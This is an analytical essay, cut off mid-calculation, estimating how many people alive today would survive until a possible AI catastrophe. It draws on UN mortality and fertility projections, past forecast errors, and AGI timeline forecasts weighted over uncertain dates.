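The UN's medium projection implies that 88 percent of people alive today will still be alive after fifteen years and 72 percent after thirty. These figures depend on forecast death rates. Errors as large as those forecasters have made since the 1960s would change the fifteen-year figure by about one percentage point at most and the thirty-year figure by about two. A much larger change would require a medical revolution or a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people.

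| Assumption about death rates | Alive after 15 years | Alive after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| UN medium projection | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| No improvement after 2026 | 87.2% | 70.3% |
| 10 percent above the projection at every age | 87.0% | 71.1% |
| Half the projected rates from year 5 | 91.5% | 80.4% |
| Half the projected rates from year 15 | 87.8% | 78.4% |
| A disaster that kills 5 percent of people at every age | 83.4% | 68.8% |

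The first row is the headcount. Each of the others applies different death rates to the mid-2026 population at each age and adds the resulting difference to the headcount figure. The age-by-age method is rough, so the rows can be compared only to within a few tenths of a point.

Raising every death rate by 10 percent lowers the share of today's people still alive after thirty years by only 1.3 points, although 28 percent of them die in that time. Many of the extra deaths each year are of old people who would have died within the thirty years anyway. At either set of rates, an 85-year-old has almost no chance of living another thirty years, and a five-year-old is very likely to. The higher rates most affect the chances of people who are now between about forty and seventy.

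### If death rates stopped falling

The second row approximates the UN's constant-mortality projection by holding the 2026 world life table fixed. Under this assumption, about 50 million fewer of the people alive today survive fifteen years than in the medium projection, and 170 million fewer survive thirty.

The gap in the UN's own projections is probably somewhat wider, perhaps one point after fifteen years and three after thirty, because a fixed world table doesn't account for the growing share of old people who will live in countries with high death rates. Without improvements, that shift would slightly raise the world's death rates at older ages.

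Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, did a similar calculation to find how long humanity would last if nobody had been born after 2024. Without births, everyone alive in a later year was already alive at the start, so their population totals are also counts of survivors. They compared the size of each five-year age group in 2024 with the size of the same group five years earlier, when its members were five years younger, and reused those ratios for every later step, which keeps death rates constant.

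Swanson and Tayman calculate that 81 percent of the 2024 population would still be alive after twenty years and 56 percent after forty, compared with 83 and 60 percent in the medium projection. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of death rates no longer falling, because the ratios they use cover 2019 to 2024 and so build the pandemic's deaths into every later period. They repeated the calculation with UN data and again found 56 percent alive after forty years. Their UN-based figure of 7.1 billion survivors in 2045 looks like a mistake, because it is higher than the 6.84 billion in the medium projection, which assumes that death rates fall.

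### How accurate past projections were

The UN has a good record of projecting total population. Our World in Data's article *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compared projections since 1968 with the latest estimates. Most were within 1 or 2 percent, and none was off by more than 5 percent. This is only a weak test of the projected death rates, because errors in births and deaths can cancel out in the total.

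Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, compared the death rates in UN forecasts made between 1951 and the late 1980s with later estimates for 1950 to 1990. In every forecast and every five-year period he could check, the world's actual death rate was lower than the UN had projected. A forecast from the 1950s was too high by 0.7 deaths per hundred people a year, because it assumed the rate would fall slowly and then stay at 1.7 per hundred from 1975. Starting with the 1965 forecast, the average error was only about 0.06 per hundred.

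With today's population, an error of 0.06 deaths per hundred people would be about five million deaths a year, or about 1 percent of today's population over fifteen years and 2 percent over thirty. The share of people alive today who survive would change by less, because some of those deaths would be among children born in the meantime and some of the people spared would die before the target date anyway.

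This record suggests that the surviving share is more likely to be too low than too high. But forecasters have sometimes been too optimistic, especially when a country's health suddenly got worse. Keilman found that UN forecasts for the Soviet Union put death rates too low, after life expectancy there stagnated and, for men, declined between 1970 and 1985. AIDS caused errors in both directions. Buettner's (2020) history of the UN's projections compares successive estimates of life expectancy in Zimbabwe at the height of the epidemic. The 1992 edition gave 57.3 years and the 2002 edition 33.1, while the 2019 edition, which had much better data, estimated 43.7.

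Errors like these matter less for the world as a whole. According to the US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), projections made 25 years ahead missed a country's life expectancy by an average of 4.3 years, whether too high or too low. When overestimates and underestimates could offset each other, the average error was 0.52 years. Part of the 4.3-year error came from incorrect estimates of life expectancy at the start of the projections.

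The same volume simulates a large error in projected mortality for an imaginary country resembling Brazil. The projection puts life expectancy after fifty years 9.2 years too low. After thirty years, the projected population is only 3 percent too small, but the projected number of people aged 75 and over is 24 percent too small. Nearly all the missing people are old enough to have been alive at the start, so the projection probably undercounts the survivors by closer to 5 percent.

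### What Covid-19 did to the surviving share

The COVID-19 pandemic is the largest recent shock to world mortality. It lowered life expectancy by 1.7 years, but only briefly. Our World in Data, using UN estimates, puts the rise in deaths in 2020 at around five million.

If the whole pandemic killed 20 million people, four times the increase in deaths in 2020, the toll was equal to about 0.25 percent of the 7.95 billion people alive in mid-2021. Many of the dead were old and would not have lived another fifteen years. If they had the same chance of living that long as people in their sixties, 65 percent, the pandemic lowered the share of people who survive fifteen years by about 0.16 percentage points. The effect would be smaller if they were in poorer health than that before infection.

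A fall of 1.7 years in life expectancy sounds much worse than that because the figure for 2021 assumes that people face that year's death rates all their lives, as if the pandemic never ended. Death rates around 15 percent above normal would be enough to cause that fall. If they had stayed that high for fifteen years, the surviving share would have dropped by a little over one percentage point.

### How AI could change death rates before a catastrophe

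Before any catastrophe, AI could help people live longer by speeding up medicine, or it could kill many of them in a smaller disaster. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considered both possibilities in a model of when to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He focused on the period around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but before it is fully deployed.

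Bostrom doubts that medicine would lower death rates quickly in that period. Most deaths now come from ageing and disease, so AI would have to improve medical treatment to make a big difference. Many new treatments need long clinical trials, and then more time to reach enough patients around the world. He suggests that harm could come faster, since specialised AI systems might spread the ability to make more lethal biological weapons, allow attacks by huge swarms of drones, or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a major war. He concludes that if death rates change dramatically around that time, the change is "likelier to be for the worse than for the better".

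Bostrom's argument about delay is convincing for a catastrophe within five or ten years. It is weaker for a catastrophe thirty years away, because trials and roll-out can both finish in that time, and he says that an effective treatment for ageing is more plausible if AGI is several decades away. His claim that harm is more likely than benefit is harder to assess, because he gives reasons for it but doesn't estimate how likely either is.

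Recent research gives little reason to expect a sudden improvement on past trends. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Arolas, 2025) forecasts how long people born in successive years will live, using several methods. Life expectancy had been rising by 0.46 years from one birth year to the next. According to HealthDay's news report on the study, *Pace of improvement in life expectancy has declined*, this pace fell by 37 to 52 percent, depending on the method.

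The slowdown affects the surviving share less than it first appears, because more than two-thirds of the slowdown comes from death rates under the age of twenty, and most people alive today are already older than that. The same caution applies to past gains in life expectancy. Buettner reports that world life expectancy rose by 25 years between the early 1950s and the late 2010s, in large part because deaths before the age of five fell from 213 to 40 per thousand births.

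Death rates could fall faster with existing medicine. Gietel-Basten (2025) modelled 28 countries and territories up to 2050 and argued that governments worried about population decline would do better to reduce preventable and treatable deaths than to encourage births. Using existing treatments avoids the wait for trials, but health services would have to deliver them to more people.

Halving death rates, as in the table, is far more ambitious. If they fell 0.75 percent a year, which matches the medium projection, halving them would take 92 years. Halving them by year five would give a 70-year-old roughly the yearly risk of death that a 62-year-old has now. If that happened everywhere at once and lasted, about 310 million more of the people alive today would still be alive after fifteen years, and 660 million more after thirty.

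Even then, a fifth of today's population would be dead after thirty years. The old death rates would still apply for the first five years, and people saved from one cause of death would go on ageing. The benefit would go mainly to people already middle-aged or old. Among people now in their sixties, 36 percent would live another thirty years, compared with 15 percent in the medium projection. Among those under twenty, the share would rise only from 96 to 98 percent.

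If the breakthrough needed another ten years of trials and roll-out, it would not change the fifteen-year share. The thirty-year share would still rise by six percentage points, three-quarters of the gain from the earlier breakthrough.

A disaster that killed 5 percent of humanity today would kill about 415 million people, about twenty times the pandemic toll assumed above. That is fifty extra deaths per thousand people worldwide. When the UN Population Division estimates adult death rates, it treats five extra deaths per thousand in one country as a significant crisis.

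If the disaster killed 5 percent of people at every age, it would multiply the surviving share by 0.95, whatever year it struck. That would take 4.4 points off the fifteen-year share and 3.6 points off the thirty-year share. The thirty-year loss is smaller because more of the victims would have died of something else by then, even without the disaster.

The victims' ages could matter more than the date. If all 415 million were between twenty and forty, as might happen in a war fought mainly by young adults, the thirty-year share would fall by about 4.5 points. If a disease killed the same number of people aged seventy and over, the fifteen-year share would fall by 1.3 points and the thirty-year share would hardly change. These figures exclude later deaths from famine or the collapse of health services, which could outnumber the initial deaths.

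Lower death rates and a disaster can also nearly cancel out. If death rates halved from year five and a disaster then killed 5 percent of people at every age, 87 percent of today's population would be alive after fifteen years, one percentage point less than if neither had happened.

### How many people are alive now?

The number of survivors also depends on the size of today's population, which nobody knows exactly. According to Our World in Data, the UN estimated 8.045 billion people for mid-2023 and the US Census Bureau estimated 7.979 billion, a difference of 66 million, or 0.8 percent. If those 66 million have the same mix of ages as everyone else, the surviving share stays the same and the number of survivors changes by 0.8 percent, or just under 50 million after thirty years.

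Some past errors were larger. Buettner notes that the UN's first estimate of the 1950 world population was 2.406 billion, 5.1 percent below the 2019 edition's figure. Estimates for individual countries have been much further off. Bhutan reported about a million inhabitants when it joined the UN in the early 1970s, and the UN relied on that number for decades. After a 2005 census, the UN cut its estimate for 1970 to 297,000. Keilman mentions a 1991 Nigerian census that counted 88 million people when demographers had expected 123 million, but Buettner says the census missed many people.

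An error in the count of people alive today can change the number of survivors substantially while barely changing the share who survive. If the current world total were 5 percent too low, there would be another 415 million people. If they were as young as the population of Africa, about 80 percent of them would live another thirty years. That would add about 330 million survivors but raise the surviving share by only 0.4 percentage points.

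Undercounting old people would have the opposite effect on the share. Keilman found that the UN's starting figures in the 1960s and 1970s understated the number of elderly people by up to 8 percent, but this error had disappeared by the 1980s. If today's figures understated the number of people aged seventy and over by 8 percent, the fifteen-year and thirty-year shares would both be about 0.4 percentage points too high.

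The UN Population Division also warns that errors in the ages recorded in censuses and death registers tend to make death rates at older ages look too low. Its analysts decide country by country whether and how to correct for this. The estimates may change again with the next edition. Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024) lists July 2027 as the expected date of its next update from the UN.

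## How do births before the catastrophe change the number of people exposed?

*How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, Our World in Data, 2023, since updated) reports 132 million births and 63 million deaths worldwide in 2025. The UN projects around 135 million births a year for the next two decades. At that rate, about four billion people would be born over thirty years, and some 3.9 billion of them would still be alive at the end. They would more than replace the 2.3 billion of today's people who die in the meantime, so the number of people exposed would rise towards ten billion.

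| Years after mid-2025 | People exposed (billions) | Of these, alive in 2025 (billions) | Born in the interim (billions) | Share born in the interim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.23 | 8.23 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 8.57 | 7.92 | 0.65 | 8% |
| 15 | 9.18 | 7.23 | 1.95 | 21% |
| 30 | 9.85 | 5.96 | 3.89 | 39% |

The figures follow the UN's medium projection. The five-year row uses Liu's count of children under five in 2030. Liu gives no figures for 2040, so the fifteen-year row starts with the 1.935 billion people aged 10 to 24 in 2050, who are those born between mid-2025 and mid-2040. Adding back about 15 million who would die between 2040 and 2050 gives 1.95 billion. The thirty-year row is also an estimate, based on Liu's figures for 2050.

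The UN Population Division's figures for three groups of countries provide a check on the last row. In 63 countries and areas the population has already peaked, and the Division expects their combined 2.29 billion people to decline by 14 percent by 2054. Another 48, with 825 million people, should peak by 2054 and be 5.3 percent larger that year than now. The remaining 126, with about 5.05 billion, should grow by 38 percent. The total for 2054 is 9.8 billion people, which is consistent with the last row's 9.85 billion a year later.

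When someone alive today dies, both the number of today's people still alive and the number of people exposed fall, while a birth raises only the number exposed. Using today's population of 8.23 billion for both is a small mistake at five years, when it is about 4 percent too low for the number exposed and 4 percent too high for the number of today's people still alive. At thirty years, it is 16 percent too low and 38 percent too high.

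By the mid-2060s, people born after 2025 would outnumber the survivors from 2025. The number exposed would be growing slowly by then. Statistics Times puts world population growth at 0.83 percent in 2026 and 0.5 percent in 2046, so the yearly increase falls from 69 million people to about 47 million. Births hardly change over those twenty years, but deaths rise as the population ages.

### Why births stay level while families get smaller

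The UN Population Division estimates that at 2024 birth rates the average woman would have 2.25 children over her lifetime, down from 3.31 in 1990, and it expects 2.1 by the late 2040s. The fall from 2.25 to 2.1 would by itself reduce births by about 7 percent. But so many girls are already alive that the number of women aged 15 to 49 should grow from nearly 2.0 billion to around 2.2 billion by the late 2050s, which would roughly offset the fall.

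This effect of a young population is called population momentum. To measure it, the Division calculates how much the population would grow with no migration, constant death rates and fertility at replacement level, where each generation is just large enough to replace the one before. The world would still gain around 1.4 billion people by 2054, or 79 percent of the growth in the medium projection. Falling death rates account for another 19 percent of that growth, and fertility above replacement level accounts for almost none.

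Momentum can also keep the population growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis concluding that global fertility has probably fallen below replacement this year, for the first time in history. If so, there will be fewer births than the UN expects, but births will still exceed deaths for many years.

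### Why the dispute over fertility leaves the survivors alone

The number of people born in the interim depends on how many births there are each year and how many of those children live until the catastrophe:

B(t) = sum over each year from now to t of births in that year × the chance of living from birth to year t

The number of survivors from today's population, N × S(t), has no births in it. If women had half as many children from tomorrow, B(t) would fall by about half and the surviving share would stay at 72 percent after thirty years. (Fewer pregnancies would mean fewer deaths in childbirth, but that would hardly show in a total of six billion.)

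The main forecasters disagree about births much more than about the size of today's population. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, expects smaller families than the UN does. Its 2024 forecast, *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, puts world fertility at 2.23 children per woman in 2021, 1.83 in 2050 and 1.59 in 2100. The uncertainty range for 2050 is 1.59 to 2.08, so the UN's figure of 2.1 for the late 2040s is just above it.

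By a rough calculation, this gap means about 350 million fewer people alive in 2055. If both forecasts move in a straight line between the dates they give, IHME's fertility is about 3 percent below the UN's in 2025 and 12 percent below it in 2050, and averages 8 or 9 percent below it over the thirty years. Applied to the UN's numbers of women, that gives about 340 million fewer births. Another 20 million or so births are missing because some of the girls not born would have become mothers before 2055. The difference in people alive is slightly smaller than the difference in births because a few percent of these children would have died young.

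Under IHME's fertility forecast, about 9.5 billion people would be exposed in 2055 instead of 9.85 billion. Of these, 3.54 billion would have been born in the interim instead of 3.89 billion, or 37 percent of the total instead of 39. IHME's forecast of total population, published in 2020, peaks at 9.73 billion in 2064, so 9.5 billion in 2055 looks about right.

IHME also forecasts death rates itself, so its full projection could give a different number of survivors from the UN's. The disagreement over fertility would not contribute to that difference.

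A newer model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University projects a much lower world population, peaking at 9.0 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻) in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). With six billion of today's people still alive then, only about three billion people, or a third of everyone exposed, would have been born in the interim.

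It is hard to get a peak of 9.0 billion by changing births alone. With the UN's starting population and death rates, births would have to average about 105 million a year over the thirty years, yet still equal deaths at the peak, when deaths will be nearly 100 million a year. That would require most of the fall from today's 132 million births to happen in the first ten years or so. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick may therefore be starting from fewer people than the UN, or assuming more deaths, so the difference between 9.0 and 9.85 billion shouldn't be attributed entirely to a disagreement about future fertility.

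### What the forecasters disagree about

The UN Population Division assumes that fertility will keep falling where families are large and recover slightly where women have fewer than two children on average. It bases the recovery on 39 countries where fertility fell below two and then rose for at least two consecutive five-year periods. These countries illustrate what a recovery looks like, but because all of them had one, they can't be used to estimate how likely it is. IHME made this criticism of an earlier UN model, which left out countries such as Thailand and Greece where fertility had stayed low.

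In IHME's historical fertility data, 47 countries and territories had at least one year of higher fertility after a low point below replacement, but only three got back above replacement. This is weaker evidence against the UN's projections than it sounds, because the UN doesn't expect a return to replacement either. For the countries whose populations have already peaked, it expects an average of 1.4 births per woman in 2100.

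The recovery makes little difference within thirty years. The UN expects these countries to have 11 million births in 2054, with a 95 percent chance of between 8.2 and 14.6 million. If births fell steadily to the bottom of that range, the world would have only about 40 million fewer people in 2055. So most of the gap of 350 million people between the UN and IHME projections must come from countries that are still growing.

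Fertility has recently fallen a little faster than the UN expected in Nigeria, Kenya, Niger, Uganda and Zambia, but more slowly than expected in Pakistan, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Yemen and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. 红星新闻 reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found a continuing downward trend in 219 countries and territories and no clear sign of long-term stabilisation in any. That finding and the UN's own large downward revision over the past decade make a total somewhat below 9.85 billion more likely than one above it.

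As a rule of thumb, if women had 0.1 fewer children on average, starting now, there would be about 6 million fewer births a year. A catastrophe thirty years from now would then expose about 180 million fewer people. For a catastrophe five years from now, the reduction would be about 30 million, less than half a percent of the people exposed.

### Where the people born in the interim would live

Many of them would live in Africa. IHME forecasts that sub-Saharan Africa's share of the world's births will rise from 29.2 percent in 2021 to 41.3 percent in 2050. If the share rises steadily, the region will have about 36 percent of all births between 2025 and 2055, or roughly 1.4 billion of the 3.89 billion people in the table. Higher child mortality would reduce that figure slightly, and some people would move abroad.

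Today's population is distributed very differently. *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* puts Africa, including the north, at 19 percent of the world in 2026. Because Africans are young, their share of the survivors after thirty years would be slightly larger, about 21 percent.

The 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked, including China, Japan, Germany and Russia, have 28 percent of the world's people but only 11 percent of its births, according to the UN Population Division. Their annual births should fall from about 15 million in 2024 to 11 million in 2054, as the number of women of childbearing age shrinks by a third. That adds up to about 390 million births over that period, a tenth of the world total.

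The share of exposed people who are not yet born would vary widely between countries. In countries whose populations have already peaked, only about a fifth of the people living there in 2054 would have been born between now and then. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the UN expects the population to double, the share would be 60 percent or more, even if four-fifths of the people living there today were still alive.

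Geography affects the totals only if the catastrophe kills part of humanity, since in an extinction everyone dies. If a war fought with AI-controlled weapons killed people mainly in China, Russia and Europe, most of the victims would be people alive today. A famine that was worst in the fastest-growing countries would kill many more people who have not yet been born, because half of those born between now and 2055 would still be under 15 that year.

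### Which people should count?

People who accept all of this arithmetic can still disagree about which number measures the loss. In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many writers on AI risk (and where someone also posted a mortality table for today's population), one participant imagined a person who sets events in motion today that reliably end the human race in 2035. Depending on one's moral intuitions, the loss could cover:

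- only those of today's people who are still living when the end comes
- the whole population of 2035, including children born since 2025
- that whole population plus the descendants it would have had, perhaps with less weight on later generations.

In that ten-year example, about 8.9 billion people are alive in 2035, and 7.6 billion of them were already alive in 2025. If the catastrophe comes in 2055, 9.85 billion people are alive then, and 5.96 billion of them were already alive in 2025.

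The case for counting only people alive at both dates came from another participant, who had first assumed that someone who cared only about the present eight billion would also care about people born over the next twenty years. On reflection, that seemed to the participant to be the same as caring about future people, since everyone in the future will at some point have been born. By this reasoning, anyone who leaves out future people must also leave out a child born in 2030. Counting only people alive at both dates gives 5.96 billion after thirty years.

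The participant who drew up the list disagreed, and gave as a reason for counting everyone alive at the time of the catastrophe that causing someone not to be born seemed different from waiting until they are born and then killing them. The same intuition lies behind Lewis's example of the bomb with a thousand-year timer. Counting everyone alive at the time gives 9.85 billion people for a catastrophe in 2055. The participant guessed that counting only the people alive at both dates would be the least common of the three positions.

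Adding the descendants extends the calculation past the date of the catastrophe, so the result depends on where it stops. Liu's figures for children under five in 2050 and 2100 imply about 5.5 billion births between 2055 and the end of the century. Adding those births alone would raise the loss from 9.85 billion to more than 15 billion. Without a stopping point, the result depends on how much weight later generations are given. If births continued at 120 million a year indefinitely and each year's births counted 1 percent less than the previous year's, the descendants would add 12 billion. With a 3 percent annual reduction, they would add 4 billion.

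Counting everyone alive at the time of the catastrophe, instead of only those already alive today, raises the total by 8 percent if the catastrophe comes in five years and by 65 percent if it comes in thirty. By comparison, replacing the UN's fertility forecast with IHME's lowers the number of people exposed in thirty years by less than 4 percent. Fertility forecasts don't affect a count of only the people alive at both dates, but a count that includes descendants depends on them for the decades after 2055, when the two forecasts move further apart.

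## What share should be used when the date is unknown?

Nobody knows when an AI catastrophe would come, so the surviving share has to be an average over the possible dates, with the likelier ones counting for more:

expected surviving share = sum over all years t of w(t) × S(t)

The weight w(t) is the chance that the catastrophe comes t years from now, given that it comes at all. The weights for all the years add up to 1.

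Suppose a forecaster thinks that a catastrophe, if there is one, has a 60 percent chance of coming in five years, a 25 percent chance of coming in fifteen and a 15 percent chance of coming in thirty. With the surviving shares from the UN's medium projection, the average is

0.60 × 96.3% + 0.25 × 87.8% + 0.15 × 72.4% = 90.6%

Someone who expects a late catastrophe might reverse the weights, putting 15 percent on five years and 60 percent on thirty. The average share then falls to 79.8 percent. In a population of 8.23 billion, that means almost 900 million fewer people would still be alive when the catastrophe came.

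Each date's weight is its probability given that a catastrophe comes at all. If the forecaster puts the overall chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent, the chances for the three dates are 6, 2.5 and 1.5 percent, and each has to be divided by 10 percent to get its weight. Leaving out the division gives 9.1 percent, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person alive today will die in the catastrophe. With the correct weights, extinction would kill an expected 746 million of the people alive today (8.23 billion × 10% × 90.6%), compared with 823 million in the usual calculation.

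People who disagree about the risk can therefore use the same surviving share. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of the chance of an AI doomsday, including 10 to 20 percent from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton also says that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. If the two men agreed on when a catastrophe would come, assuming one did, they would agree on the share of people alive today who would still be alive then.

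### Why the average date gives a different answer

The surviving share should be averaged across the possible dates, weighted by their probabilities. Using the share for the average date instead gives too high a figure in both examples. In the first, the average date is 11.25 years away (0.60 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.15 × 30), when 91.3 percent of today's people would still be alive. That is 0.7 points higher than the correct average, a difference of more than 50 million people. With the weights reversed, the average date is 22.5 years away and the error is slightly larger.

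Using the share for the average date gives too high a figure, because deaths among people alive today speed up over time. Delaying the catastrophe ten years past the average date lowers the share more than bringing it ten years forward raises it, so uncertainty about the date lowers the expected share. In an extreme case, if a catastrophe were equally likely to come tomorrow or in fifty years, the average date would be 25 years away, when 78 percent of people alive today would still be alive. The expected share would be 74 percent, the average of 100 percent for tomorrow and 48 percent for fifty years from now.

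If the possible dates all fall within about fifteen years, taking the surviving share at the average date gives nearly the same result as averaging the shares across all the dates. This is because the share falls at an almost constant rate over that period, roughly 0.8 percentage points a year. If a catastrophe were equally likely in each of the next ten years, both methods would give about 96 percent.

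If there is a small chance of a very distant date, using the average date can instead make the share too low. If a catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of coming in five years and a 10 percent chance of coming in 300 years, the average date is 34.5 years away, when about 67 percent of today's people would be alive. But the correct average share is 87 percent, because the 10 percent chance of a distant date can lower the average by at most 10 percentage points, however distant the date is.

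Forecasters usually publish the median date, which the event is equally likely to come before or after, but this is often an even worse choice. In the first example, the median is five years because that date has 60 percent of the weight. It gives a surviving share of 96.3 percent, which is almost six points too high because the median does not depend on how far away the later dates are.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

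AI forecasts are mostly about what AI systems will be able to do. The prominent forecast with the earliest dates comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, says that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

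The group had changed its mind quickly. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the member who expected the fastest progress gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The biggest influence on the November forecast was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Even in the group's most aggressive model, the chance of an effect this large by November had been less than 4 percent.

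Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that the evidence doesn't support the whole forecast. METR studied how much AI had sped up AI research, not whether an excellent AI researcher would soon lead to an AI that excels at everything else. Sceptics have long argued that this second step will be slow because it needs data from outside AI research. Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff reported large productivity gains in informal polls, but he calculates that a sevenfold gain would mean the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. A survey at OpenAI, which asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best models, implied a gain of about 1.3 times.

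Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, falls between the two. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much slower forecast, from a survey in April and May of AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts expected a 25 percent chance of it by 2039, a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. To count as AGI, a system on the market had to beat nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every office occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

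Users of the forecasting website Metaculus give dates much closer to the AI Futures Project's. In 2026, their median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a 25 percent chance by March 2028 and a 75 percent chance by October 2036. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, points out problems with the site's definition of such a system, which requires robotic skills that AI may be slow to acquire but doesn't require the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. The site's forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI, which could make their dates too early.

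We can turn these forecasts into weights by assuming that a catastrophe would come at the same time as the forecast milestone. The table also shows the result if it came ten years later.

| Forecast | Years assumed until the milestone | Surviving share at the milestone | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 1 (50%), 5 (35%), 15 (15%) | 96–97% | 88% |
| Metaculus | 1, 3, 7, 20 (25% each) | 94% | 85% |
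| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 8, 18, 31, 54 (25% each) | 73% | 62% |

The top row puts the chance that AI outperforms top experts before 2028 at 50 percent, the middle of the published range. The weights for later years are only illustrative. If the first year's weight were 65 percent and the rest were divided in the same proportions, the share still alive at the milestone would be 97.3 percent, and with a weight of 35 percent it would be 95.6 percent.

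The other rows use one date from each quarter of the published distribution. The experts' last quarter runs from 2065 to 2100, and moving its date from 2080 to 2090 would lower their average share from 73 to 70 percent. Using only their median date of 2050 would give 79 percent.

The experts' row also leaves out the 20 percent chance that no majority of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrived in the 2100s in all of those cases, fewer than a fifth of today's people would still be alive by then, and the row's average would drop to about 60 percent.

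Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. In another example, the survey's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

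Eighteen months of fast progress is weak evidence about the 2050s. It is stronger evidence against the experts' early dates than against their late ones, because an obstacle nobody has met yet could delay AI for decades. However, the survey predates the METR report, and the panel had already raised its expectations of AI's impact since the previous summer.

The Metaculus forecast has moved in the same direction. In late October 2025, the median answer to the same question, Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was June 2033, with a 25 percent chance of a date after June 2045. A similar calculation with those dates gives a surviving share of about 88 percent at the milestone. Changes in the forecast raised the share by six points within a year or so, more than any of the errors in UN death rates considered earlier would change it.

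### From a capability to a catastrophe

All these forecasts concern the abilities of AI systems, not when people would die. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until an AI has some ability from the time until it affects the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. The surviving share depends on the last of these. If AI escaped human control in 2028 but killed nobody until 2048, t should be 22 years, counting from 2026, not two.

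A long delay between AGI and a catastrophe could therefore matter as much as disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Adding ten years to the dates in the table lowers the surviving share by eight or nine percentage points for the two faster forecasts. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2028 and a catastrophe twenty years later should use a lower share than one who expected both in 2040.

In many possible futures, AGI arrives and no catastrophe follows. Metaculus forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. If that is right, 99 percent of the futures covered by a forecast of AGI should be left out of the average unless a catastrophe happens later. In the remaining 1 percent, AGI may not arrive at a typical date.

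In particular, AGI might be more dangerous if it came soon, because researchers would have had less time to learn how to control it. If a catastrophe comes at the same time as AGI or not at all, the weight for each year is

w(t) = chance of AGI in year t × risk if AGI comes in year t, divided by the sum of that product over all years

Suppose AGI is equally likely to come in 5, 15 or 30 years, and the risk of catastrophe is 20, 10 and 5 percent respectively. Weighting each date by its risk gives weights of 57, 29 and 14 percent, and an expected surviving share of 90.4 percent. If the risk were the same at every date, the share would be 85.5 percent. The higher early risk raises the share because it makes any catastrophe more likely to come early.

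Terrorists might use a specialised AI to make a biological weapon before anyone builds AGI. A government might also pause AI development, which would delay both AGI and whatever followed it. Lifland and colleagues call for such a pause, but their own dates assume there won't be one.

### A young man's chances, as calculated in 2022

The same averaging works for one person if S(t) is replaced with that person's chance of being alive at t. In 2022, a pseudonymous author on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated how likely he was to die from AI. He was 23, lived in the UK and wanted to show that the danger affected people already alive, regardless of one's views on future generations.

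He took the yearly chances of AGI from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. For the risk of catastrophe once AGI exists, he used the 7.9 percent figure from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He used a British life table for his chance of dying from other causes at each age. He calculated that over the next thirty years he had a 3.7 percent chance of dying from AI and a 5.3 percent chance of dying from natural causes. He concluded that if he died within that time, the chance that AI would be the cause was 41 percent (3.7 divided by the total of 9.0).

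The commenter nostalgebraist found a mistake in the spreadsheet. For natural deaths, the author had multiplied the risk at each age by the chance of living to that age. For AI, he had added up the yearly risks without this adjustment. His total therefore counted deaths from AI in 2050 even in futures where he had already died in a car crash in 2035.

The corrected sum multiplies the AI risk in each year by the chance that he is still alive:

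chance of dying from AI = sum over years of AI risk in that year × chance of being alive then

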